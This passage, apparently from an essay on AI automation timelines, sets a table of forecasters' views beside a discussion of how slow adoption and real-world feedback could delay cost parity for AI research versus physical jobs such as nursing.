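| Ege Erdil | Full automation by 2040 (median) | Too few chips for experiments will probably limit the gain |
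| Naam | Rapid progress, but no sudden explosion | Each round of improvement adds too little to the next |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | No date | AI is much weaker at open-ended work, and organisations adapt slowly |

Slow organisations would delay wide deployment more than they would delay cost parity, because AI does not become more expensive when a company takes ten years to reorganise around it. But slow adoption can also delay the capability date. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss how some systems, such as self-driving cars, have to fail in the real world before developers can improve them. Developers can collect that experience only as fast as customers let them, and customers may not want to use a system until it works well.

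This limit matters much less for AI research, because an AI company can use its own models immediately and learn from their mistakes. The feedback could therefore produce an excellent AI researcher years before it produced a reliable nurse or electrician. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for white-collar work assumes that such a researcher could quickly acquire the other skills. If it had to learn them from customers, patients and building sites, cost parity could come in the late 2020s for AI research and well after 2030 for nearly all work.
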